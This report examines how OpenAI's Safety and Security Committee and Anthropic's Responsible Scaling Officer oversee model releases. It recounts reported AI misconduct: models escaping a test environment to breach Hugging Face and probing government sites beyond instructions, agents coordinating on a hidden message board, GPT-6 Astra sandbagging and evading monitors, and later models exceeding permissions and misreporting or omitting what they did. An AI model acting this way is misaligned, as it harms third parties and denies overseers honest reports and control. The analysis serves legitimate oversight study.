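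The law partly addresses this conflict by requiring directors of both organizations to consider only the mission on safety questions. They must also take yearly training on their duties, given by outside lawyers and the Group's own chief compliance officer. Still, a director who has approved the Group's revenue targets may find it awkward to hold back its main product, even when the charter requires it.

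Not For Private Gain also objected to the directors' business ties. Altman is the only employee on the Group's board, but the coalition says most directors of the two organizations have commercial connections that could affect their judgment. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are large enough customers of OpenAI to be profiled on its website. The Group's board decides which of its directors count as independent.

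The Foundation has its own financial interest in the Group. It held about 26 percent after the restructuring, a stake that the coalition valued at close to $200 billion in September 2026. It controls the Group through a special class of stock with the sole right to appoint the Group's directors, whatever the size of its stake. But a delay that took 5 percent off the Group's value would cost the Foundation about $10 billion on paper, ten times the minimum it planned to spend in the year from March 2026. The mission-only rule forbids SSC members to consider that loss, even though the money would go to charity.

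### Paul Christiano's appointment

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC. From 2017 to 2021 he led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, and he later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He is a non-voting observer on the Group's board. His appointment gave the SSC a second member with technical expertise in AI and no vote on the company's commercial business.

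The attorneys general had given OpenAI until late October 2026 to have a second director who served only on the Foundation's board. Christiano's appointment satisfies Delaware's version, which requires two directors who are not on the Group's board. California's version requires "at least one current NFP director" (NFP is the agreement's term for the nonprofit) besides the chair. Christiano would not count if "current" meant already in office in October 2025, but the more natural reading is in office when the deadline arrives.

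Christiano (2026) explained the reasons for joining in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*. Christiano put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 percent within a year and 15 percent within three, while stressing that these estimates were subjective. Christiano argued that AI systems may soon do AI research without human help. These systems could then build increasingly better ones, and six months of this could bring more progress in algorithms than the previous decade. Meanwhile, developers train their systems to collect as much reward as possible, which could lead a system to seek power and hide what it is doing.

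Christiano did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level, but he thought OpenAI could reduce it significantly "if OpenAI rises to the occasion". Among other measures, he wanted developers to slow development when necessary. He also wrote that his joining neither endorsed nor criticized OpenAI's practices, and that outsiders should judge the company by behavior they can verify.

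He is also a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests advanced models. There he will recuse himself from everything to do with OpenAI and from all model evaluations. These recusals prevent a director of the OpenAI Foundation from examining OpenAI's models, or its competitors', for the government, but they do not limit what he can do on the SSC. They also mean that the center cannot use one of its best-known experts for much of its central work.

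### What the committee can find out

Kolter can attend every meeting of the Group's board and its committees, and he receives whatever the Group's directors receive, including any extra information on safety. This would have helped in 2022, when OpenAI's directors depended on Altman to tell them what the safety reviewers had decided. But he is entitled only to information that reaches the Group's board. The Preparedness Framework also lets the SSC demand reports from management, though if staff or executives keep a problem to themselves, the SSC has to know enough to ask about it.

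In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In May some employees had noticed AI agents communicating through an improvised message board, but had not understood what this meant. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the SSC about earlier failures of this kind. OpenAI said the SSC would oversee its investigation. Even a diligent committee would have struggled, because the company itself took about a week to realize that its models were behind the attack.

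Part-time directors need staff to follow up on such things. The SSC should be able to get them, because the Group must give the Foundation, free of charge, the people, research and models it reasonably needs, and the Foundation's board settles disputes about what is reasonable. But the coalition found no public evidence that the Foundation had anyone dedicated to overseeing the Group, although it had hired people to make grants. The Foundation also had no chief executive. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in 2026 that the Group was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization". He had been asked about research staff, which may explain the answer, but his description leaves out the Foundation's power to halt the Group's releases.

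The SSC has no staff of its own, so it depends on the Group's safety teams. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded one of them, the preparedness team, in July 2026. OpenAI denied this and said the team remained, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, who then wrote to the SSC and two other OpenAI bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they argued that the dismissals had left former colleagues afraid to speak openly and unsure which contacts with outside experts the company still allowed. The three have a grievance against their former employer, but two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. If employees are now more cautious about what they write down or pass on, the SSC will learn less.

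Outside assessors could give the SSC evidence that has not passed through the team preparing a launch, if their findings go to it directly. In November 2026 OpenAI began hosting independent evaluators from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on its premises. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* assigns them to examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring.

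### The dispute over nonprofit control

When OpenAI restructured, some critics doubted that the Foundation would have much power. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's later court testimony that the SSC had twice formally requested a delay weakened that argument.

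The attorneys general were more hopeful. Jennings said the resulting structure "requires primacy for safety and security", and both promised to enforce it. Bonta said he would be "keeping a close eye on OpenAI", and Jennings said her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom". They made these promises around the time of the deal, before the Hugging Face incident and most of the coalition's complaints.

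Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI "compliant" with its commitment that the SSC can halt releases, based on Kolter's testimony. It rated the contractual approval right "presumed compliant" because OpenAI had disclosed nothing about it. It rated both resources for the Foundation and the mission-only rule "potentially noncompliant". Its evidence on the mission-only rule is mostly circumstantial. The Hugging Face incident shows that OpenAI made poor safety decisions, but it doesn't prove that directors were thinking about money.

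OpenAI answered one of the coalition's complaints within days by appointing Christiano as a second director without a seat on the Group's board. In announcing the appointment, the OpenAI Foundation credited the attorneys general with helping to strengthen its governance, which it said is stronger with people who are "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". The coalition had also asked OpenAI to publish the 2024 consent and the wording of the SSC's contractual rights, and to explain when and how the SSC had used its powers. The coalition suggested including this information in the public report that the Group must issue on its mission at least once a year.

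## How OpenAI decided to delay models and pause training

OpenAI was delaying models over safety concerns a year before its larger troubles of 2026. In June 2025 Altman postponed the company's open-weight model, whose weights anyone would be able to download, because its researchers had made an unexpected discovery that he thought was worth waiting for. On July 11 he postponed it again, with no new date, to allow more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas, because OpenAI could not take the weights back once they were released. Before the model came out on August 5, staff trained copies of it to be as dangerous as they could make them in biology and hacking, and the Safety Advisory Group concluded that even these copies stayed below the High threshold.

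It is unclear whether the SSC had any part in this. In November 2025 the Associated Press asked Kolter whether his committee had ever halted a release. He said it could request a delay until OpenAI had certain protections in place, but would not say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings were confidential.

Six months later, he gave more detail under oath in Musk's lawsuit. He testified that the SSC had twice formally requested a delay and had at times held up a release by asking for more data. This is the best evidence that the committee has used its power, although OpenAI was a defendant and stood to gain from showing that its oversight worked. A request is also weaker than an order to halt, and if management agreed both times, the requests did not test whether the SSC could have insisted.

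Kolter gave this testimony in May 2026, so both requests came before the delays and pauses that OpenAI announced that summer and autumn. One of the requests may have concerned the open-weight model. Otherwise, none of the SSC's known interventions matches a delay that OpenAI announced publicly.

### The Hugging Face breach and the first training pause

The first training pause followed the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by two OpenAI models. GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced, unreleased model targeted Hugging Face as a likely source of models and data that would help them finish an internal test, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026).

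On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that, immediately after the breach, the company had stopped running its frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. The company fairly quickly restored a restricted way of running code, then reviewed the remaining jobs one by one to decide which could resume.

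OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model practices on tasks, often with real tools, and the training strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score. A model that is good at hacking can therefore do damage during training, before it is released. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer, while staff used smaller runs to check how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked.

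Fortune (2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But on September 1, OpenAI wrote that it had paused training after the incident to harden its training systems, which suggests that the pause was a fairly direct reaction.

The two-week slowdown seems to have been over by the time OpenAI announced it. TechSpot complained that the company never said when the slowdown started or when work would return to its normal pace, and wondered how much a threat from Senator Bernie Sanders had to do with it. The timing gives that theory little support, because OpenAI had already restricted its research clusters and announced a delay to its next model when Sanders posted on August 10.

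Before resuming training, OpenAI required new security measures: stronger isolation for any job that ran code written by a model, tighter limits on internet access, and wider monitoring. It restarted the large run on August 28, once these were in place, but continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs.

The new monitoring rules also give some staff standing authority to pause a model's activity. Automated detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it works and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If the teams can't establish conclusively within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

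Under this rule, work stops when there is doubt, whereas the Preparedness Framework lets the chief executive launch a model without waiting for the Safety Advisory Group to finish. Staff can stop training and testing but not a public release, and OpenAI did not explain who may restart the activity afterwards. The word "expects" also leaves some room for a team under pressure to let a run continue. Still, this is the only power to stop work for which the August announcement specifies both the holders, who are employees, and a deadline for them to act.

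### The delay and release of GPT-6 Astra

On August 7, OpenAI announced that it was delaying Astra, the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out a Critical rating for cybersecurity. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It also extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent (a system that takes actions by itself) and promised to have government agencies and safety organizations test the model.

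A White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration that it planned to delay Astra's release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). So OpenAI made the decision itself. It had not announced a launch date, so the length of the delay can't be calculated.

The Preparedness Framework's broader rule for a Critical model barred further development until OpenAI had specified the protections. Yet on August 18 OpenAI was continuing some Astra training and testing under the stricter controls, while a significant number of other jobs remained paused.

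OpenAI could answer that the rule applied to models that had reached a Critical rating, and that in August it had only failed to rule one out. It confirmed the rating on September 1, in the same post where it judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release. If the rule is read that way, the public record shows no day when it required OpenAI to stop everything. A company that decides when to confirm a rating can avoid such a rule without breaking it, whether or not it means to.

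There was little doubt about Astra's ability. In one test, it found and exploited two previously unknown flaws. In another, it built an attack that could run commands on a computer as soon as the browser opened a particular file.

OpenAI said its safeguards had to cover the risk that people might use Astra to attack others and the risk that Astra might attack someone without being asked. On the first risk, it reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of requests meant to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also initially limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

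To test for the second danger, OpenAI based an evaluation on what had gone wrong at Hugging Face. It gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and left a tempting target in the surrounding systems to see whether they would attack it instead of solving the task. With its usual safeguards switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the target in 56 percent of tests. Astra never tried, and OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date.

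OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. Developers often watch for bad intentions by reading a model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers. OpenAI's accompanying *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information there. It also reports that when testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately underperform without being caught and sometimes got past the monitors on sabotage tasks.

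OpenAI pointed out that most of these results came from tests in which staff had told the model to hide. But according to Transformer, an AI policy newsletter, OpenAI admitted in its system card that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, was "very worried" that Astra was already doing so on safety tasks it didn't like.

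OpenAI answered that it relied mainly on the model's alignment, with monitoring as an extra layer. But most of the evidence for that alignment came from tests, and good test results are harder to trust when a model can hide its reasoning. This doesn't mean the release was a mistake. Somebody at OpenAI weighed the evidence and judged the remaining risk acceptable, in a much closer call than most launches.

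### The second training pause

On September 25, OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents went beyond their instructions while searching federal government websites. Hours later it paused training of its latest models, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Transluce, a group that evaluates AI systems, separately reported that agents apparently belonging to OpenAI had tried and failed to hack into a Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this.

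The pause covered the training that lets OpenAI's most capable models use tools, according to *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026). Stanciuc also noted that an OpenAI agent gained access to Australia's Medicare portal in June, a month before the Hugging Face breach.

OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to have to pause again. This condition for resuming is vaguer than the one in August, when the company described the isolation and monitoring it wanted. It also doesn't specify who has to be confident, which could be the chief executive, the safety staff or the SSC.

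The second pause began exactly four weeks after OpenAI restarted its large training run. The website incidents dated from the summer, and some or all of them may have happened before the August safeguards existed, so the pause doesn't necessarily mean those safeguards failed. The incidents show more clearly that OpenAI was still finding out, or still deciding to disclose, what its agents had done months earlier.

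It is unclear when this pause ended. OpenAI released another Astra model on November 17, so it had either resumed training by then or finished that model's tool training before the pause.

### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and the company confirmed it. The model was meant to succeed GPT-6 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and to handle more demanding tasks with less human help.

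Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model was less "lazy" than GPT-6 Astra but "didn't quite meet the bar." It did not reliably stay within the scope of its task and the permissions it had, and it did not communicate well with users about the work it had done. According to Stanciuc, the Journal reported more bluntly that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes described its own actions inaccurately.

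The improvement and the failings may be connected. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reported that the model had become more persistent and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorized behavior. Suppose a user asks an agent to repair a program, but the repair needs a password the user hasn't supplied. Instead of giving up, a persistent model may search the user's files until it finds the password. If it then reports only that the program works, the user has no reason to check what else it did.

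Fazl Barez, who leads the AI Governance Initiative at Oxford's Martin School, similarly argued in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that asking a system to reach a goal does not give it permission to do anything that might help. He said oversight becomes much harder without an accurate account of what the system did, and warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a fault may leave the cause in place.

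These failings are more serious in a model that can break into well-protected systems. OpenAI's case for releasing GPT-6 Astra rested partly on the model's tendency to stay within its authorized scope. That case would have been considerably weaker for a successor that was about as good at hacking but worse at staying in scope. The Preparedness Framework may therefore have left OpenAI little choice, although Jain cited a high safety bar, not the framework.

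Jain's statement did not quantify either failing. Barez noted that OpenAI had not publicly defined its terms. Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science at City St George's, University of London, said the available information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

### Delayed or scrapped

News organizations described what happened to the model differently. The Associated Press called it a delay, while CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* said the company had "chosen not to release" it. Ray (2026) used the headline *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, and the Otago Daily Times used a stronger one, *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*. Hale (2026) is headlined *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, but its summary predicted delays.

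Whether the decision is called a delay or a cancellation affects what OpenAI had to do next. A delay would end when GPT-6.1 Astra passed its tests, while a cancellation would be final regardless of later results, leaving OpenAI to decide whether to release any replacement.

OpenAI's plans combined cancellation and delay. It would not ship GPT-6.1 Astra, which was finished, and would work on making its next models safer instead. But *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that OpenAI also planned to build future versions of GPT-6 from the same base model, the underlying system that a developer then trains further. OpenAI would therefore keep most of what had gone into Astra, and to a customer waiting for a better version, the decision would have felt like a delay.

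The decision also did not affect the rest of the 6.1 series. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model with performance close to Astra's, the day after it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6.1 Terra followed in October. Its system card, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), includes tests of whether the model respects warnings and avoids deceiving users, so OpenAI was checking it for faults of the same general kind.

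### What had changed by GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 50 days after confirming that it was withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6.1 Astra had been due in October, so customers got their upgrade 17 to 47 days later than planned.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promoted better results on demanding tasks with less computation, and treated GPT-6 Astra as the predecessor. Rojas reported that the new model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

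The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes the system card's mixed safety results in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. However, it was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested, and was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work.

That last finding is awkward because it concerns how honestly the model tells users what it has done, which was one of Jain's two reasons for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI disclosed the problem in a separate section of its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), called "Blocker Deception", but still released the model.

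There may be a good explanation. GPT-6.1 Astra could have been much worse, and GPT-6.2 Astra could be most of the way back to the old standard. Failing to mention an obstacle is also less serious than inventing a result. If the new model matches GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, OpenAI has probably repaired much of the damage to the model's respect for limits.

However, the findings that Mowshowitz lists compare the new model with GPT-6 Astra, not with GPT-6.1 Astra, the model OpenAI withheld. Without scores for GPT-6.1 Astra, outsiders cannot tell whether the models improved enough to meet OpenAI's standard or OpenAI lowered the standard. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the withheld model's results on the same tests.

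Mowshowitz took the similar scores as a sign that OpenAI was losing ground, because he already considered GPT-6 Astra badly aligned and expects tests to become more misleading as models get better at recognizing them. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI had released that met its High threshold for AI self-improvement. He credited the company for admitting this but doubted that its precautions would be enough when they mattered most.

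### Who made these decisions

| Decision | Who announced it | Who decided | Known part of the SSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model postponed, June and July 2025 | Sam Altman | Unclear | None |
| Research and training paused after the Hugging Face breach, summer 2026 | OpenAI, in an unsigned post | Unclear | Oversight of the investigation into the breach |
| Astra's development and release delayed, August 7, 2026 | OpenAI, in an unsigned post | Unclear | None |
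| GPT-6 Astra released, September 3, 2026 | OpenAI, in an unsigned post | Unclear | None |
| Training paused again, September 25, 2026 | OpenAI, in a statement | Unclear | None |
| GPT-6.1 Astra withheld, September 28, 2026 | Saachi Jain | Unclear | None |

In its posts about Astra and the first pause, OpenAI used "we" throughout and didn't say which person or committee made the decisions. Jain spoke for the company about GPT-6.1 Astra, but she may not have made the decision about it. The Associated Press attributed that decision to concerns voiced by OpenAI's researchers, which suggests that staff objected first and somebody above them accepted the objection.

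Management most likely made all of these decisions, as it does for launches under the Preparedness Framework. If management has already chosen to wait, the SSC has nothing to reverse. We therefore learn very little from GPT-6.1 Astra about what would happen if Altman wanted to launch a model and Kolter did not.

The SSC may have done more than the record shows. Kolter described a final review before releases, and in 2025 he treated the committee's proceedings as confidential, so it could have privately asked for either Astra delay. Staff may also have held GPT-6.1 Astra back because they expected the SSC to refuse it. Christiano, who wants developers to slow down when necessary, joined the committee that same month, but no evidence links his arrival to the decision.

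The SSC's role in the release of GPT-6 Astra would be more useful to know. OpenAI was launching its first Critical-rated model under a framework it was still rewriting, with a known weakness in its monitoring. If the SSC studied the evidence and approved the launch, it exercised real judgment, even if some people would have judged differently. If it was only told about the launch, the new contract between the Foundation and the Group had changed little in practice. OpenAI could say in one sentence which of these happened, without revealing anything about the model.

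### Did OpenAI's checks work?

OpenAI's tests found a problem with GPT-6.1 Astra before customers did, and the company held the model back even though its annual developer conference was a day away. Some users responded by promising to switch to Anthropic's models, according to Jackson. If OpenAI had treated its safety tests as a formality, it would probably have released the model and listed the problem as a known limitation.

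But on the same Monday the UK's AI Security Institute published a report on GPT-6 Astra, which had been on sale for more than three weeks. In simulations, the model made unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than previous OpenAI models. It created fake identities to deceive software developers and put malicious code into open-source projects. It often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, but Robert Kirk of the institute still found the behavior concerning because the model also attacked targets it had described as real.

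When OpenAI released this model, it called it its most aligned to date. Both sets of results could be accurate, since the tests were different, but they suggest that OpenAI's own testing can miss behavior that an outside tester finds within weeks. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that the company will act on a bad test result, but much weaker evidence that its testing reliably finds problems.

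Cynics had another explanation, that OpenAI withheld the model for attention. The timing gives this some support. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was due at a White House meeting on AI the next day, and Altman had recently joined other industry leaders in calling for a slowdown, so a new example of the company's restraint would have helped it. With the launch of GPT-6.1 Sol, OpenAI also had a new product to sell that week.

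Jackson expected this objection but was not persuaded. He accepted that alarming talk from AI executives has helped make their products look powerful. But he argued that many people who work on AI sincerely believe it is dangerous, and that investors had been reacting badly to talk about the safety of models, which OpenAI would have noticed. Announcing that a new model misreports its own work also seems a poor way to advertise a product meant to work unsupervised. Publicity may well have influenced how OpenAI presented the decision, but it doesn't explain the decision very well.

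### Whether a company should make this call

Jackson agreed with OpenAI's decision but objected to the company making it. He noted that OpenAI had repeatedly failed to contain its models and had apparently told officials nothing for weeks after its agents got into Australian government medical data. His larger argument was that every developer has a financial reason to offer the best model on the market, and a company that holds back may lose customers to one that doesn't. Even if OpenAI kept choosing well, its competitors might take advantage of the delay. He wanted governments to assess models and decide whether they were safe enough to release, as some bills in Congress would allow.

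Several scientists who commented on the news shared at least part of this view. Barez welcomed OpenAI's willingness to stop, but said such choices should not depend solely on a company's voluntary process. He also wanted a way to use third-party evaluators without letting companies capture regulation for their own benefit. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield said, "The more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change we see." Newman-Griffis wanted governments to write enforceable rules and thought talk of slowing down distracted from them.

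Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against the risks of advanced AI, had gone further after the August delay. He said in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* that a temporary pause by one company would not keep humans in charge, and that governments should stop the creation of superhuman autonomous systems altogether.

Altman's position was closer to Jackson's than one might expect. In August he wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on shared safety standards, but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime", ABC News reported. This is a reasonable defense of the individual decisions, because if no government can block a release, only the company can stop it. It is a weaker defense of continuing to rely on companies to stop themselves, because it gives no reason to expect the next company to do the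 same.

A reader of Jackson's article replied that only OpenAI could decide not to release the model, because OpenAI had created it. That is roughly right about who held the power in September 2026, but a comparison Baronchelli made counts against it as a view of who should hold that power. He compared OpenAI to a carmaker that knows its brakes sometimes fail, to argue that the company was obviously right to withhold the model. Regulators can also order such a carmaker to issue a recall, whatever the carmaker thinks of its brakes.

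Jackson's argument about incentives applies more to OpenAI's managers than to the SSC, whose members are not allowed to consider stockholders' profits when they decide on safety. This rule partly addresses the worry that a private company will put money first. OpenAI could make this case more convincingly if it disclosed what the SSC had done about GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra.

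## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer: powers and independence

Anthropic gives its standing authority over models to an employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). The RSO must approve certain decisions to develop or release a model, and shares the final say on the company's main safety assessments with the chief executive, Dario Amodei. The RSO takes part in the decision itself, while OpenAI's published framework lets the part-time directors on its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) step in after OpenAI's chief executive has decided.

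The office is based on the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary framework that Anthropic first published in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* took effect on July 8, 2026, and in mid-November it was still the newest version Anthropic listed. The policy covers catastrophic risks, meaning harms on the scale of a threat to human existence or a fundamental destabilization of global systems.

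### The officer's six duties

Under version 3.4, Anthropic has to maintain the position of RSO, and the holder is "a designated member of staff". The policy lists six duties and allows for others:

1. Propose updates to the policy as needed.
2. Approve relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, based on the company's risk assessments.
3. Review major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy.
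4. Oversee how the company carries out the policy, including whether it allocates enough resources.
5. Receive and deal with reports that someone may have broken the policy.
6. Make judgment calls on what the policy means and how it applies.

Only the second duty lets the RSO stop a model. It is the right to approve both development and release, so the RSO can refuse a training run, which OpenAI's SSC may not be able to do.

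The weak point is that the policy does not define "relevant", so it is unclear whether a cheaper version of an existing model, or a trial with a handful of customers, needs the RSO's approval. But the sixth duty lets the RSO settle such cases, which the joint board of OpenAI and Microsoft apparently could not do. For example, the RSO could rule that a small trial counts as a deployment and insist on approving it.

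The RSO's third duty is to review contracts. A sales team might promise a large customer a new model by a certain date, before anyone has assessed it. An RSO who reads the contract first can point out the problem, but the duty does not include approving contracts.

### How a Risk Report gets approved

The policy's most detailed procedure is for the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. The report assesses the dangers of the company's models and explains whether Anthropic thinks the benefits justify those dangers. It covers every publicly available model, and models that Anthropic uses only internally if they pose much greater risks than earlier ones through misalignment (pursuing goals their developers did not intend) or by automating research.

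Anthropic's experts draft a risk assessment. Colleagues then check it for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The draft and comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any development or release plans that follow from it.

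After approving the report, the chief executive and the RSO promptly send it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of outside trustees that elects part of the board. They must also send their decisions and the internal comments. Directors can therefore read a rejected objection in the critic's own words, but only after the decision, when it is harder to change.

Normally neither the board nor the LTBT has to approve anything. But both must explicitly approve the Risk Report if marginal risk analysis plays "a major role in a decision to move forward". Marginal risk analysis is Anthropic's term for the argument that its models add little danger because other companies' models already pose much of it.

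Suppose Anthropic found that a model could help people make a biological weapon and that its filters were too weak to prevent this, but wanted to keep selling the model because three competitors offered similar ones with worse filters. The signatures of the chief executive and the RSO would not be enough to allow this. If Anthropic judged the industry-wide risk to be high, the report would also have to compare its protections with its competitors', set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what it had done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

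The policy does not specify who decides whether the argument plays a major role. Presumably the RSO judges this. An RSO and a chief executive who wanted to avoid the extra approvals could present the competitors' models as only a supporting point. Hiding the argument altogether would be harder, because the company must publish the comparison even when a decision rests only partly on that argument.

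### A model ready between two reports

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports on a schedule separate from its model launches. It published one on August 14, 2026, so the next is due by February 14, 2027. Suppose that Heron, the imaginary model that is unusually good at breaking into computer networks, now belongs to Anthropic and is ready on November 14, halfway between the two dates.

Anthropic does not have to wait until February to launch Heron. Assuming the launch counts as a relevant decision, it falls under the RSO's second duty, so the RSO has to approve it. That duty does not require the chief executive's agreement, though in practice no company launches a major model against its chief executive's wishes. The board and the LTBT have no vote, and the policy does not require Anthropic to tell them about the launch in advance, although it has to brief the LTBT regularly on training, tests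 and risks.

What Anthropic has to publish depends on how Heron compares with earlier models.

| Heron's situation | What the RSP requires Anthropic to publish | When |
|---|---|---|
| On public release, and not significantly more capable than models whose risks Anthropic has publicly analyzed | Nothing separate | The next Risk Report that covers the launch date |
| On public release, and significantly more capable | An analysis of Heron's risks | When Heron launches |
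| In internal use only, with significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research | An analysis of Heron's risks | Within 30 days of Anthropic reaching that conclusion |

Anthropic itself decides which row applies. In the last row, the 30 days start when the company concludes that the risk is greater, and its staff may have used Heron for weeks by then. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on a review before internal deployment, but the RSP does not specify the steps of that review.

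Heron would also expose a gap in the policy, which has no threshold for cyberattacks, the area in which OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical. The policy's four thresholds cover help with known types of chemical or biological weapons, help with novel ones, the ability to commit sabotage in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research. The RSO could still treat Heron's skill at cyberattacks as a catastrophic risk, because the four are only the minimum that a Risk Report has to address. But the RSO would have no agreed threshold to cite if the chief executive thought the danger was exaggerated.

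A model can go much longer than Heron without a full report. Since July 2026, a Risk Report's coverage has been allowed to end up to 30 days before publication. The August report used all 30 days, so its coverage ended on July 15. If the February report did the same, it would cover models released up to January 15, and a model launched on January 16 might not get its first Risk Report until August 14, 210 days after customers began using it. Anthropic made the change so that staff would not have to rush an analysis of very recent events, which is sensible. A much stronger model would get the individual analysis in the table in the meantime, but that analysis does not go through the approval steps that the policy sets for a Risk Report.

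This also creates a problem for the rule on marginal risk. The board and the LTBT have to approve a Risk Report, and no report is due when Heron launches in November. If the case for launching Heron rests mainly on what competitors are doing, the RSO could insist on an early report and wait for both bodies to approve it, which would fit the rule's purpose. But the rule's wording would also let someone argue that Anthropic can launch in November and ask for approval in February.

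### If the chief executive and the officer disagree

The policy requires "the CEO and RSO" to approve a Risk Report but has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between them. The natural reading is that both must agree, so either can block approval.

If the RSO refused to approve Heron and Amodei launched it anyway, Anthropic would break its own policy. Most such disputes would probably end in a compromise, such as better filters or a smaller first group of customers. Otherwise, Amodei could ask the board to decide.

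Amodei might also be able to replace the RSO. The policy does not specify who appoints the officer, who can remove them, or why, and it does not require Anthropic to announce a change. Unless Anthropic's bylaws or a board resolution prevent it, he could name a more agreeable officer on Thursday morning and launch Heron that afternoon without breaking any rule in the RSP.

The dismissed officer could make this harder by raising safety concerns in public. Anthropic has promised not to use non-disparagement agreements that could discourage former employees from doing so. The unredacted Risk Report also goes to at least 200 employees, some of whom would notice if the new officer approved something despite the report's case against it. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures. The firm would find out whether an RSO had approved Heron,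 but it is not meant to judge whether approval was a good idea.

An RSO has less leverage over a Risk Report than over a launch, because the report mostly covers models that customers already use. Refusing to sign it would delay the report but leave those models on sale. To get a model withdrawn, the RSO would have to treat keeping it on the market as a deployment decision, an interpretation the policy neither requires nor rules out.

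### What the officer could once point to

Earlier versions of the RSP gave the officer firmer grounds for saying no. The 2023 version sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), required stronger safeguards at higher levels, and set precise rules for testing. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that tests in one area were not designed to establish a required safety margin. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, but they show that precise rules are useful because anyone can tell when the company has broken them.

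In October 2024, version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* replaced many of the fixed tests with a written argument. It allowed the company to deploy a model if the model's abilities were far enough below the danger thresholds, or if the required safeguards were in place. The new version also expanded the RSO's duties.

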